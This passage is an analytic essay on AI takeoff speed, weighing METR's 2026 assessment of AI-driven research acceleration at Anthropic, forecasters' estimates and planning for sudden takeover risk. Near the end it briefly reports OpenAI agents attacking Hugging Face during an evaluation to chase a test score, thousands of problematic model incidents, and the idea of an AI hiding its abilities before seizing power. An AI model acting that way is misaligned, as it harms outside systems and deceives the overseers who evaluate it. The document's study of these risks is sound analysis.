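An acceleration could also be narrow. Cunningham and colleagues separate the abilities that help AI improve algorithms, which are all the feedback loop requires, from the broader abilities that matter to the economy. AI might become extraordinarily good at programming, mathematics and other work that a computer can check, while improving slowly at jobs that depend on judgment or on data that nobody has collected. Cunningham and colleagues consider a narrow acceleration more likely in the near term than a broad one.

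The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who expects superintelligence by 2030, argues in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026) that gains from automated research would not stay narrow. He accepts that today's systems are narrow, but says AI research has many measurable goals that stand in for general progress, such as how well a model predicts text it has not seen and how quickly it learns an unfamiliar video game. He also points out that researchers developed the transformer, the design behind today's language models, for translation, and that it turned out to work for images and much else. He expects automated research eventually to produce as much progress in a single year as there was between GPT-3 and GPT-6.

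Critics reply that choosing the right goals is most of the work of research, and that a system can raise its score on a poor measure without becoming more useful. Many of these models also leave out the role of data. Patel says that a study he funded found that better data explained more of the progress in pretraining between 2019 and 2026 than better network designs did. He found that most of the improvement came from better ways of filtering text and generating artificial examples. Machine learning researchers do this work without expertise in other fields, so AI could take it over. The finding therefore supports the sceptics less than it would if the progress had depended on new facts about the world, which an algorithm cannot invent.

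His argument is stronger for pretraining than for later training on real jobs, where companies may need records of how people do the work or feedback that takes months to arrive. If those inputs are scarce, the loop could produce a superhuman AI researcher that is still a mediocre manager. That system might eventually find a way to learn from far less data, and the acceleration would then spread beyond AI research. The models leave the most room for a jump here, because they treat research as a steady flow of improvements and cannot represent a single discovery that removes the main bottleneck.

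### Evidence that could prove either side wrong

People who expect a software explosion would be wrong if the research gained from each extra point of ability stayed below the threshold even after AI had taken over most research tasks. They would also be wrong if software progress slowed sharply whenever growth in compute slowed, because that would mean the gains had depended on new chips. Sceptics would be wrong if a laboratory with constant staff and chips took less time to achieve each successive doubling of efficiency.

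Laboratories have most of the data needed to check models of this feedback loop. Cunningham and colleagues ask them to publish how fast their software efficiency is growing, how they divide research spending between people, experiments and running AI models, and how much of their technical progress comes from AI. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute devoted to running coding models internally had grown 100-fold in six months. Without the starting share, readers can infer little from that growth about how important running these models has become to its research.

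Finding out whether thinking can replace experiments requires a more deliberate test. Cunningham and colleagues suggest giving research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and compute, or, more cheaply, asking managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the compute or both. Doubling may be too small a change to show the answer. In the formula used earlier, twice the labour with the same compute raises output by 46% if the elasticity is 2 and by 33% if it is 0.5, a difference that ordinary variation between teams could easily hide. The gap becomes large only when labour grows many times over. No company could hire enough people for that experiment, but one could run it with AI researchers once they are good enough to replace human ones.

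## Reading the 2026 measurements of faster AI development

In August 2026 Anthropic began showing METR some of the internal data that models of the feedback loop lack. METR worked with the company until 29 October to find out whether its progress had accelerated, how much of any acceleration was due to AI, and what might prevent further acceleration. METR published the results on 5 November in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*.

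METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast in October 2026 as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. This estimate covers only "well-specified tasks", which have clear instructions and a clear standard of success. METR would not be surprised if the true speedup were closer to 1.3 times or 3 times.

### The data behind the estimate

METR saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, records of how efficient Anthropic's algorithms had become, and figures on training compute, staff numbers, code output and spending on AI agents. It also interviewed about 15 key employees. The interviews left out particularly sensitive topics, and Anthropic denied a few requests for data. According to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for its work, though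 AI companies give it access to their models.

The main measurement uses the AECI, Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Thomas notes in *Claude aide Anthropic à développer ses prochains modèles* that the estimate varies even more across the methods METR tried.

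The figure could be too high or too low. Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make any later period look fast by comparison. But METR saw signs that some growth rates had risen again recently, and if they had, an average over the whole year understates the current pace.

### Two years of progress in one

At 1.9 times the old rate, one year brings as much progress as 1.9 years did before, or 0.9 years extra. The confidence interval for the extra progress runs from half a year to 1.8 years.

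This is an acceleration rather than a jump, because the extra progress built up over several models. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three unreleased models and when they finished training: Model 2 (July), Model 3 (August to September) and Model 4 (September to October). If a new model appears every two months, each brings as much progress as 3.8 months did at the old rate. Subtracting the two months that have passed, as AI Impacts does, leaves a discontinuity of 1.8 months. At this pace, Anthropic would take about eleven years to get ten years ahead of its old trend.

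The 1.9 figure also compares only two average speeds. A company that doubled its pace once and then held steady would get the same result as one whose pace was still climbing, but only the second would be on the way to an intelligence explosion.

### Why METR thinks AI caused most of it

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. Anthropic kept adding compute, which can explain continued progress but not the acceleration. METR had thought a marked acceleration would be surprising, since research gets harder over time and progress depends partly on compute. For progress to accelerate anyway, some other input would probably have had to grow a great deal.

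AI labour is an obvious possible cause of the acceleration. Interviews and internal surveys were consistent with AI having doubled the pace. METR guesses that AI accounts for a majority of the current acceleration, "perhaps ≈80%" (quoted in Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*), though this is a judgement rather than a calculation. Even with compute ruled out, better data, new methods and changes in how Anthropic organises its research could also have contributed, and all of these may have improved at the same time. METR thinks that causes other than AI played a large part in late 2025, and that AI's share has grown since.

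Anthropic's staff told METR that AI speeds up research mainly by assisting people rather than by contributing on its own, though there were signs that autonomous work would soon matter more. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), summarised METR's view that AI cannot yet make the most important contributions to model training by itself. The pace can evidently double well before AI does all the research.

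The strength of the feedback loop can be roughly estimated. Suppose that Anthropic's models used to gain 10 points a year, half from growing compute and half from research, and that compute still contributes 5. At 1.9 times the old rate, the models now gain 19 points a year, so research contributes 14. If AI accounts for 80% of the extra 9 points, research without AI would have contributed 6.8, and AI has roughly doubled that. On Cunningham and colleagues' calibration, even a loop too weak to sustain itself could produce this doubling.

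METR also looked for bottlenecks and saw no evidence that limits on algorithms, data or compute would prevent further progress over the next twelve months. But its understanding of the possible bottlenecks changed several times as it learned more, and it is not confident in this conclusion.

### What outsiders cannot check

METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages. Anthropic had the right to redact anything not already public, and it removed more than half of the evidence METR found most informative. METR was allowed to say that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its conclusions depended on the redacted material, which they did.

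thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that the analysis of bottlenecks is among the missing material. Anthropic also removed its forecasts of how future models will score. Outsiders can see the overall trend in the AECI, including the unreleased models, but they cannot test those models, confirm the finding about compute or repeat the reasoning behind the 80%. METR acknowledges that the public has to rely on its judgement more than would be ideal. It adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so full publication might not have settled the matter either.

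McCandlish accepts that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but defends them, saying the details are commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster. That is a reasonable concern, particularly for anyone worried about a race. But the redactions mean that only METR and Anthropic have seen the evidence for the claim most relevant to takeoff, that AI caused the speed-up.

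A second document shows how much a vague public statement can leave out. Anthropic's public risk report of August 2026 put the acceleration at "less than a factor of 2". METR read the private version for its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the private figures and thought the public version understated the acceleration. The public wording was accurate, but it would have been equally accurate for a factor of 1.2.

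McCandlish promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis within weeks. On 10 November the company told investors that it had met the threshold in its safety policy for AI-driven acceleration, but it based this on what it expects from future models rather than on a new measurement. An earlier version of the same filing had warned that Anthropic might not notice a significant acceleration until after it had happened, and on 2 November the company added that this had already occurred. Benchmark scores are available only after the research that produced them, so even an honest and well-informed laboratory will measure its pace late.

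Later assessments may be easier to check. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes a separate arrangement that gives six METR employees office space at Anthropic and access to many of its internal systems. Under it, Anthropic can require only narrow redactions, and METR can dispute them in public.

### A step at Mythos, or a lasting change of pace

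A sceptic could accept METR's figures and still deny that research has sped up, because Claude Mythos Preview may have been a single large step in April 2026, after which progress returned to its old rate.

Mythos Preview's own scores give this reading some support. Anthropic calculated that its best models had been gaining about 13.6 points a year on the AECI and that Mythos Preview scored 5.8 points above that trend. The gap equals about five months of progress, close to the four months suggested by the figures Todd used. Claude Opus 4.7, which Anthropic released after Mythos Preview, was only one point above the same trend, as one would expect if Mythos Preview scored well because it was unusually large rather than because Anthropic had become faster at research.

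However, a step of 5.8 points is too small to explain the whole year's gain. Added to the usual 13.6 points, it would give 19.4, or 1.4 times the old rate. Reaching 1.9 times the old rate takes 25.8 points, which would require a step of 12.2. The table compares a step of that size with a lasting change of pace. Both start from zero in October 2025 and, by construction, reach the same gain a year later.

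| Date | Old rate continues | Step of 12.2 points in April 2026, then the old rate | Lasting rate of 1.9 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2026, after the step | 6.8 | 19.0 | 12.9 |
| October 2026 | 13.6 | 25.8 | 25.8 |
| April 2027 | 20.4 | 32.6 | 38.8 |
| October 2027 | 27.2 | 39.4 | 51.7 |

Fitting a straight line to the data can make a one-time step look like an acceleration. If models had appeared at even intervals through the year, and progress had continued at the old rate except for a 5.8-point step in the middle, the fitted line would rise about 1.6 times as fast as before. That is within METR's confidence interval, so the interval alone does not rule out a step.

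The best evidence against a single step comes from the models that finished training after Mythos Preview. thezvi writes that one can argue for a single step from the public models alone, but that the internal models make this argument untenable. The system card for Claude Haiku 5.5, a smaller Anthropic model, had put the acceleration at 1.7 times. METR's figure was higher because it included newer unreleased models, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). If progress had returned to its old rate after April, adding models from the summer and autumn should have begun to lower the estimate.

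This argument rests on only a few models, and 1.7 and 1.9 are well within each other's margin of error. But METR's finding about compute makes it harder to explain the later models as a series of unusually large training runs, so a lasting change of pace seems more likely than a step. The two readings in the table differ by about six points by April 2027, as much as the step at Mythos Preview, so the next few models should make the answer much clearer.

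Anthropic could also have been catching up with its competitors, or growing from an unusually low base. Epoch AI's public records show no comparable doubling in 2026. Public models lag behind internal ones, so the records do not contradict METR, but they are a reason not to assume the whole industry has doubled its pace.

### Progress on tasks that are easy to check

The acceleration might be real but narrow. The AECI relies on tasks whose results are easy to verify, and METR lists this among the reasons its estimate could be too high. Scores on such tasks may rise faster than the models' ability to do work with vague goals.

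Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the gap between benchmark forecasts and practical work is widening. He draws on OpenAI's and Google's records of how their own staff use AI. Between June and October 2026, the length of real research tasks that OpenAI's systems complete 80% of the time grew far more slowly than METR's benchmark trend would suggest, and also more slowly than in *AI 2027*, a well-known scenario of a very fast takeoff.

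Naam's data are more relevant to the feedback loop than a benchmark, because they come from people trying to get research done. But they concern OpenAI, and Anthropic has released nothing comparable. They also measure how much AI can do without help, while METR found that AI sped up Anthropic's research mostly by helping people. A researcher whose AI assistant fails at a third of long tasks can still work much faster if the failures are quick to spot.

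As evidence on the other side, METR mentions that growth in the AECI has sometimes understated growth in real-world effects. The rise in reported software vulnerabilities after Mythos Preview is a possible example. On balance, the measurements support a doubling for well-specified work but don't establish how large the effect is elsewhere.

Perplexity, which measures how uncertain a model is, on average, about the next fragment of text, is another measurement that could help. According to thezvi's *AI #196*, OpenAI published in late November how the perplexity of its pretrained models had improved over time, and asked other companies to do the same. Perplexity covers all kinds of writing, including writing that a computer can't mark right or wrong. But it leaves out whatever a model gains from later training, and the easiest improvements in text prediction may not be the ones that make a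 model a better researcher.

### Why METR distrusts employees' own estimates

In informal Slack polls, Anthropic employees who used the company's most capable internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive, double what staff had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. METR treats these answers as very weak evidence because respondents gave them little thought and because speeding up individuals does not speed up the whole company to the same degree.

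An average can also hide large differences between people. The LessWrong user wunan quotes an earlier Anthropic system card in which heavy users reported a median gain of 2x but a mean of over 3x. A few very high answers must have raised the mean.

In a 2025 experiment, METR found that open-source developers believed AI had made them about 20% faster when it had slowed them down by about 20%. In May 2026, METR (2026) criticised Anthropic for relying on a staff survey in an earlier risk report, citing the small sample, the framing of the questions and the difficulty of getting accurate answers. Anthropic had used that survey to argue that risk was low, so METR has distrusted such surveys whether they suggested little acceleration or a lot.

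People may also mean different things by productivity. When METR (2026) surveyed AI users that spring, the median respondent reported working three times as fast but estimated that the value of their work had risen only 1.4 to 2 times. AI makes some tasks so quick that people do them even when they are barely worth doing, which raises speed more than value.

Thomas Kwa, a METR researcher, tried to avoid relying on opinions by starting from Anthropic's report that each contributor merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026) assumed that coding had been half of a researcher's job and that AI gave no help with the rest. In a standard economic formula, an eightfold rise in one of two equally important inputs multiplies output by the square root of eight, or about 2.8.

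The weak point is the assumption that a line of code is still as useful as it was. If AI needs twice as many lines for the same function, the real increase in code is fourfold and the gain falls to a factor of two. Some of the new code may also be of little use. Others at METR disagree with Kwa's conclusion, and he considers about 2.5 times a reasonable central estimate.

Even a correct figure for individual productivity has to be converted into a figure for research speed, which also depends on compute. Kwa cites a rough formula from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, in which research speed is proportional to researchers' productivity raised to the power of 0.55 if compute stays the same. A 2.8-fold gain in productivity then makes research about 1.8 times as fast. A twelvefold gain would make it 3.9 times as fast, about double the acceleration that METR measured. Some of the difference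 may arise because the polls asked about the newest model while METR's figure covers a whole year, but the employees' answers are probably too high.

### How much of the research Claude leads

Anthropic also publishes an index of the share of its AI research and development that Claude "leads", with people supervising. By its account, that share rose from under 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August. Anthropic used its own models to rate the work, which makes the figures hard to verify.

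Todd, whom thezvi quotes, extended this trend and projected that Claude would lead Anthropic's research by mid-2027 and might come close to automating it fully by the end of that year. The extrapolation assumes that the remaining work is no harder to automate than the work Claude already does, though in most automation the easy tasks go first.

The share of work that AI leads is also a poor guide to speed. If Claude did its 26% instantly and everything else took as long as before, the whole process would take 74% as long, making it only 1.35 times as fast. If METR's estimate of the acceleration is roughly right, much of it must therefore come from AI's help with work that people still lead, as Anthropic's staff said in their interviews.

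### Naam's September case after METR's report

Before METR published, Naam had made the fullest recent case that no intelligence explosion was in sight. Noahpinion summarizes it as four arguments: AI could automate only short pieces of research, each gain in ability would produce a smaller speed-up than the last, faster progress would require exponentially more compute and money, and the rate of AI progress showed no sign of rising.

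METR's report most directly addresses the claim about the rate of progress. Anthropic's pace seems to have risen, although part of the evidence comes from models that Naam could not have known about. The report only partly addresses the claim about resources. Faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration, but compute kept growing, and METR did not show that the acceleration would continue if that growth stopped. The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas, whose work Noahpinion also describes, find that AI progress has accelerated while each unit of progress has become more expensive.

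Naam's point about short tasks still stands, but it supports a weaker conclusion than he wanted. If AI assistance alone can double the pace of development, then AI's inability to finish long tasks unaided doesn't prove that the feedback loop is weak. METR reports that it did not observe strong diminishing returns, but it cautions that it may be missing important bottlenecks, and most of the relevant evidence is redacted.

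Naam's estimate that the loop would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself is harder to reconcile with METR's findings. In the simple model of Yudkowsky's k, progress settles at 1/(1 − k) times its pace without AI. A loop five to ten times too weak has a k between 0.1 and 0.2, which would make research at most 25% faster. The rough doubling implied by METR's estimates would need a k of about 0.5, so the loop would only have to become twice as strong to sustain itself. That k would be about 0.4 if compute had contributed nothing to the old rate of progress, and about 0.6 if it had contributed two thirds.

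These values depend on METR's 80% guess and assume that the pace has settled. If the pace is still rising, k could be higher, and the same doubling could be the early stage of a self-sustaining loop.

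## Turning the arguments and evidence into a probability

A forecaster can combine the arguments and evidence using Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability when evidence comes in. She gives each scenario a starting probability and multiplies it by a likelihood, which is how probable the observed evidence would have been if that scenario were true. She then divides each product by the sum of the products, so that the results add up to 100%. Only the ratios between the likelihoods matter, so doubling all of them would not change the results.

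### A worked update over three scenarios

Suppose she starts with 30% for a jump, 30% for fast continuous takeoff and 40% for gradual progress. The history of technology suggests only 5% for a jump, but she might choose 30% if she thought historical comparisons were no help. Astral Codex Ten describes people playing "reference class tennis", in which one side compares AI to the Industrial Revolution and the other compares it to the nuclear bomb. Yudkowsky had concluded by 2013 that such comparisons contradict one another too much to settle the question.

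Her evidence is that developers have built many intermediate systems, several companies are close competitors, and AI has sped up research before being able to do it alone. She gives this record a likelihood of 0.1 if a jump is coming, because on a strict reading of the classic arguments the decisive system has no predecessors nearly as capable. She gives it 0.6 under fast continuous takeoff, which requires intermediate systems and a feedback loop that starts while people are still doing the research. She gives it 0.3 under gradual progress, which also requires intermediate systems but makes a large speed-up in research less likely. These likelihoods are judgements, and someone who defends the old theory might put the first at 0.5 because the theory is compatible with such a record.

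| Scenario | Start | Critic's likelihood | Product | Result | Defender's likelihood | Product | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jump | 30% | 0.1 | 0.03 | 9% | 0.5 | 0.15 | 33% |
| Fast continuous takeoff | 30% | 0.6 | 0.18 | 55% | 0.6 | 0.18 | 40% |
| Gradual progress | 40% | 0.3 | 0.12 | 36% | 0.3 | 0.12 | 27% |
| Total | 100% | | 0.33 | 100% | | 0.45 | 100% |

The critic and the defender agree about the starting probabilities, the facts and the arithmetic. One ends up with nearly four times the other's probability of a jump only because they disagree about what the old theory predicted. That disagreement doesn't affect how the other two scenarios compare. In both versions, fast continuous takeoff starts out less likely than gradual progress and ends up 50% more likely.

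### What the old theory predicted

It isn't enough for the defender to say that the theory never ruled out this record, because a likelihood of 0.1 doesn't rule it out either. A theory compatible with many histories has to divide its probability among them, which leaves less for each. In this example, the record leaves the probability of a jump unchanged if its likelihood under the jump scenario is about 0.43, the weighted average for the other two scenarios. A likelihood of 0.5 raises the probability slightly, from 30% to 33%, which commits the defender to the odd view that years of useful intermediate systems are weak evidence that a jump is coming.

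She could defend that view by reading the theory broadly. According to Astral Codex Ten, the process Yudkowsky described in 2008 could take anywhere from a few hours to a few years, depending on where one starts measuring. The post also illustrates his position with an AI whose effective IQ triples every year. The rise from 5 to 15 produces a paper in a minor journal, and the rise from 66 to 200 transforms society. The record fits both descriptions well. But an AI whose IQ triples every year is exactly on trend, so this example belongs under fast continuous takeoff. The broad reading makes the record more likely only because it no longer predicts a jump.

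The narrow reading, in which AI skips levels of ability, fits the record less well. Astral Codex Ten suggests that if AI followed the pattern of chimpanzees and humans, there would be a few decades of useful toys and interesting specialists until somebody suddenly got it right. Systems that help a leading company improve its models about twice as fast are well beyond toys. Yudkowsky had a reason to expect a misleading record, since an AI planning to seize power might hide its ability until it was ready. But such hiding would explain a run of disappointing systems better than it explains the rapid improvement people have seen.

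But Yudkowsky expected fairly steady progress until shortly before the end, and Bostrom often described several possible paths without choosing one. A likelihood of about 0.2 seems fair to both men. With the same starting probabilities, it gives a 17% chance of a jump.

### What forecasters said in November 2026

Several forecasters published new probabilities after METR's 5 November report on Anthropic's acceleration. Christiano gave his in the Hinton Lectures, organised by the AI Safety Foundation, and in an interview with Patel, *Paul Christiano* (2026). The AI Futures Project, which published *AI 2027*, revised its forecasts in Lifland, Halstead and colleagues' *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026). Kokotajlo, a member of the project, then discussed the prospects with Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, in Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026).

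| Forecaster and date | Question | Probability | What it concerns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano, around the 2021 debate, reported by Astral Codex Ten | Will takeoff be fast, by his output-doubling test? | About 1 in 3 | Acceleration, with or without a jump |
| Christiano, lectures, November 2026 | Will AI take over, if developers build it as quickly and easily as they can? | About 1 in 2 | An outcome |
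| Christiano to Patel, 16 November 2026 | Will superintelligence exist within a year, if development does not slow? | About 1 in 3 | A date |
| Christiano to Patel, 16 November 2026 | Will AI take over within a year? | Nearer 10% than 1% | An outcome and a date |
| Lifland and colleagues, 10 November 2026 | Will a superhuman AI researcher arrive in 2027, without a substantial deliberate slowdown? | Likely | A date |
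| Lifland and colleagues, 10 November 2026 | Will AI that can automate all white-collar work arrive before 2028? | 35–65% | A date |
| Erdil to Patel, 27 November 2026 | Will AI research feed on itself, with a fixed stock of chips, and produce something like ten years of progress in six months, within three years? | 10–20% | Acceleration and a date |
| Kokotajlo, in the same discussion | The same | Over 50% | Acceleration and a date |

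None of these questions is about whether AI will skip levels of ability. Christiano's 2021 estimate of 10% to 20% for something like Yudkowsky's more abrupt world still addresses that more directly than anything he or the others said in November.

Christiano gave two estimates of one in three that are easy to confuse. The earlier one was about the shape of economic growth, whenever it happened, and the later one is about whether superintelligence will arrive within a year. They are connected, because if superintelligence caused the economy to double in 2028, there would have been no time for a four-year doubling first. But steep, unbroken progress could lead to that outcome. In the interview, his main short-term worry was a feedback loop that doesn't depend on a missing insight, in which AI automates more and more of its own development and rapidly increases the amount and quality of research.

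thezvi quotes him as saying that his most obvious mistake had been to expect much slower progress. Two developments in the previous two months had changed his mind about speed: how well AI performed on research tasks in mathematics and computer science, and the reports from METR and Anthropic. So a leading gradualist has become far more alarmed without adopting Yudkowsky's view about jumps. He is also frank about the status of his numbers. In the lectures, Christiano said that there was no quantitative model or reference class for an AI takeover, and that any figure was someone's subjective opinion.

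The AI Futures forecasts depend on two milestones. The first is a superhuman AI researcher, meaning that a company would rather dismiss all its human researchers and rely on AI than employ the world's best human researchers without AI. The second is a "top-expert-dominating" AI, which is better than the best human experts at virtually every task. Before METR's report, Kokotajlo had given a 50% chance of the superhuman researcher arriving before 2029. thezvi quotes Kokotajlo's co-author Eli Lifland as saying that his own median had moved from about 2030 to 2027.

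These changes all concern dates, and they are large for one season. On 16 August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) had written in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their forecasts had barely moved and that they felt somewhat more confident in them. Earlier in the year, Kokotajlo moved his median for AI that can replace a company's software engineers from late 2029 to mid-2028 (AI Futures Project, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026).

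Erdil and Kokotajlo disagree about something closer to Good's intelligence explosion. Erdil doubts that AI could keep the feedback loop running for many orders of magnitude by using a fixed stock of chips and roughly fixed data more efficiently. His median date for full automation is 2040. Kokotajlo thinks companies are slightly more likely than not to fully automate AI research in 2027, and that progress will then probably accelerate a lot. The exact question they were answering is also a little unclear. Erdil gave his 10–20% for the next three years, but Patel wrote in his summary that Erdil gives around 20% to AI more competent than any human expert before 2029, a shorter period.

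Ten years of progress could happen in six months without a jump. If a company released a new model every month, each would bring as much progress as 20 months did at the old rate. Subtracting the month that had passed leaves a discontinuity of about 1.6 years. If the company released nothing until the six months were over, outsiders would see a discontinuity of 9.5 years, just short of what AI Impacts counts as moderate. An explosion could therefore be continuous inside the company but look like a jump to everyone else.

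The same distinctions apply to surveys of experts. Answers about when AI will match people are forecasts of timing, while answers about whether progress will become many times faster once AI does most research are forecasts of an explosive aftermath. To learn whether experts expect human-level AI to emerge suddenly, researchers would have to ask them whether people will already be using slightly weaker systems when the first human-level one arrives.

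Some of the November figures are also conditional on nobody slowing development down. A reader might accept Christiano's one in three on that condition, but think a slowdown is 50% likely and would cut the chance to 5%. Her probability of superintelligence within the year should then be about 19%.

### Why a short timeline is not evidence of a jump

A forecast that transformative AI will arrive in 2027 can assume steady progress rather than a sudden takeoff. One method in the November update extends the recent rate of AI progress and assumes that automation will not speed it up any further. Lifland and colleagues found that even this method put the arrival of the superhuman researcher before the end of 2027. A sudden takeoff could also come in 2060, after decades of slow progress.

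Short timelines may even count slightly against the most abrupt scenario. According to Astral Codex Ten, if takeoff is sudden, conventional wisdom just beforehand will still be that transformative AI is thirty years away. By November 2026, several prominent forecasters thought it might be a year or two away, because they could see systems improving and helping with research. Those signs gave them some warning, but this is weak evidence against a sudden takeoff because these forecasters don't represent conventional wisdom.

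### Counting each piece of evidence once

In the worked update, the forecaster assigned likelihoods to the record as a whole. If she had treated its three parts as independent and applied all three likelihoods (0.1, 0.6 and 0.3) to each part, the probability of a jump would have fallen from 30% to 0.4%, and the probability of fast continuous takeoff would have risen to 85%. She would have been far too confident, because the parts have a common cause. A rich industry that spends heavily on AI will tend to produce many systems, several close competitors and early use of AI in its own research.

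The choice of starting probability can lead to the same mistake. Shah's 5% already accounted for the long search for easy discoveries in AI. Someone who starts from his figure and then lowers it because the field is crowded uses much of the same information twice. The counts of other technologies don't have this problem, since they contain almost no information about AI.

A forecaster could make a similar mistake in the other direction by counting the same evidence of acceleration more than once. Besides the estimates of 1.7 and 1.9 times the old rate, thezvi mentions one of at least 1.5 in the system card for Claude Opus 5.5. All three come from largely the same series of Anthropic's scores. Suppose a forecaster gives fast continuous takeoff a 30% probability and thinks such an acceleration is twice as likely if that takeoff is coming as if it isn't. Updating once takes her to 46%, but updating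 three times, as if the estimates were independent, would take her to 77%. thezvi had already allowed for what the companies said about their own progress, and so made only a minor change when METR published.

Forecasters who rely on the same source are not independent either. METR's report was the biggest influence on Lifland and colleagues, and one of Christiano's two main reasons for changing his mind. The report relies on Anthropic's data. If METR has overestimated how much AI contributed, these forecasts will probably all be wrong in the same direction. Naam makes a similar complaint about earlier charts of an approaching takeoff, many of which use METR's time horizons.

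By a standard formula, if n forecasters are equally accurate and the correlation between their errors is ρ, their average is as accurate as the average of n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent forecasters. Five forecasters with a correlation of 0.8 are equivalent to about 1.2 independent ones. The extra forecasters still add some information, because people can read the same report differently. thezvi put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%, and warned that some people were starting to treat superintelligence in 2027 as a baseline.

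The methods in the November update overlap too. Many of them start from the same estimate, that AI had made progress 1.7 times as fast, so the agreement among their dates, which run from February 2027 to mid-2028, is less independent than it looks. The earliest date comes from keeping only the runs of the group's existing model in which AI had sped up progress by that much by November 2026. Before the report, the probability of such a speed-up was below 4% even in Kokotajlo's version of the model, the most aggressive one.

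Keeping only the runs that match is right if the model is sound, but a result this surprising is also evidence that the model is wrong. Suppose a reader was 90% confident in the model and thinks the result had a 20% chance if the model is wrong. Her confidence in the model should fall to about 64%. Lifland and colleagues looked for reasons why the model had been wrong and reached no strong conclusions, which is a reason not to be very confident in the February date.

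### A probability for a jump

The worked update started from a deliberately generous 30%. A forecaster who trusts the history of technology would start at 5%, or odds of 1 to 19. She might then double the odds to allow for the human evolutionary leap and Yudkowsky's better forecast of the olympiad result. If she gives the record a likelihood of 0.2 under a jump and keeps the average of 0.43 for the alternatives, the odds fall by slightly more than half, which brings her back to about 5%.

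| | Least favourable to a jump | Middle | Most favourable to a jump |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting probability | 2% | 5% | 10% |
| Arguments multiply the odds by | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Likelihood of the record if a jump is coming | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Probability of a jump | 0.5% | 5% | 28% |

A reader's probability of a sudden takeoff exceeds a quarter only if she makes the favourable choice at every step, and even then it stays below one half. To reach one half from the middle column by changing only the strength of the arguments, she would have to think them about 41 times as probable if a jump is coming as if one is not. Neither Yudkowsky's evidence from evolution nor Bostrom's account of recalcitrance is nearly that strong.

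In the middle column, the other 95% divides into about 57% for fast continuous takeoff and 38% for gradual progress. This split is much less reliable than the figure for a jump, because it depends on the invented starting probabilities of 30% and 40%, and we have no count of past technologies to replace them. It also has no deadline, so Erdil could accept the 57% and still give only 10–20% to an explosion in the next three years.

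## Deciding whether to plan for sudden takeoff as the main case or as a tail risk

The value of extra effort on a scenario depends on how likely the scenario is and how much good the effort would do there, so a planner who gives a jump a 5% chance should not automatically devote 5% of her effort to it. Suppose an extra million dollars of safety research aimed at a jump would cut the risk of catastrophe by 2 percentage points if a jump is coming. The same amount aimed at gradual progress would cut the risk by only 0.1 points if no jump is coming, because developers would have time to find most of the same results anyway. Given the 5% chance of a jump, the money lowers overall risk by 0.1 points (5% of 2) if spent on the jump and by 0.095 points (95% of 0.1) if spent on gradual progress. The next million would therefore do slightly more good if spent on the jump, even though the jump is 19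 times less likely.

### Four decisions that depend on the answer

The shape of takeoff matters to a planner mainly through four practical questions.

| Question | Jump | Fast continuous takeoff | Gradual progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can developers correct safety methods by trial and error? | No, because they have no similar system to practise on | Only if they stop at an intermediate system | Yes |
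| Will smaller incidents give warning? | Perhaps not | Yes, but perhaps only weeks or months ahead | Yes, probably years ahead |
| Could one developer gain a decisive lead? | Yes, if rivals cannot copy the insight | Yes, if its lead lasts through the steepest growth | Unlikely |
| Do governments have time to act? | Only before the jump | Only with measures they have already prepared | Yes, through ordinary legislation |

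Some warning incidents have already happened. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) cites the attack as an example of models putting a good test score ahead of what their designers wanted. Olson (2026), in *AI pioneers warn of an "intelligence explosion"*, reports that OpenAI and Anthropic are investigating tens of thousands of incidents in which their models behaved in ways outside evaluators would consider problematic, and that most of these incidents caused no known harm.

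These incidents fit Garfinkel's expectation that smaller failures would come before catastrophic ones, but a planner who relies on such warnings also has to consider whether anyone will act on them. The Indian Express reported that when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a voluntary slowdown, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported him, while Nvidia's Jensen Huang and President Trump did not.

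### Planning as though there will be only one chance

Yudkowsky and Soares argue in their 2025 book that humanity will have one chance to get superintelligence right. Engineers can test safety methods only on systems too weak to overpower people, but the methods have to work on the first system that is strong enough. If the methods fail on that system, nobody will be able to correct them. The book compares this to a space probe, which engineers can test on the ground but usually cannot repair after launch.

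Someone who accepts this argument might treat a jump as her main case even if she thinks it unlikely. Preparing for a jump that never comes wastes money and perhaps delays useful technology, but if she counts on years of practice with intermediate systems and doesn't get them, the mistake may be permanent. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists as a limitation of its safety case that relevant capabilities and tendencies might change suddenly with scale.

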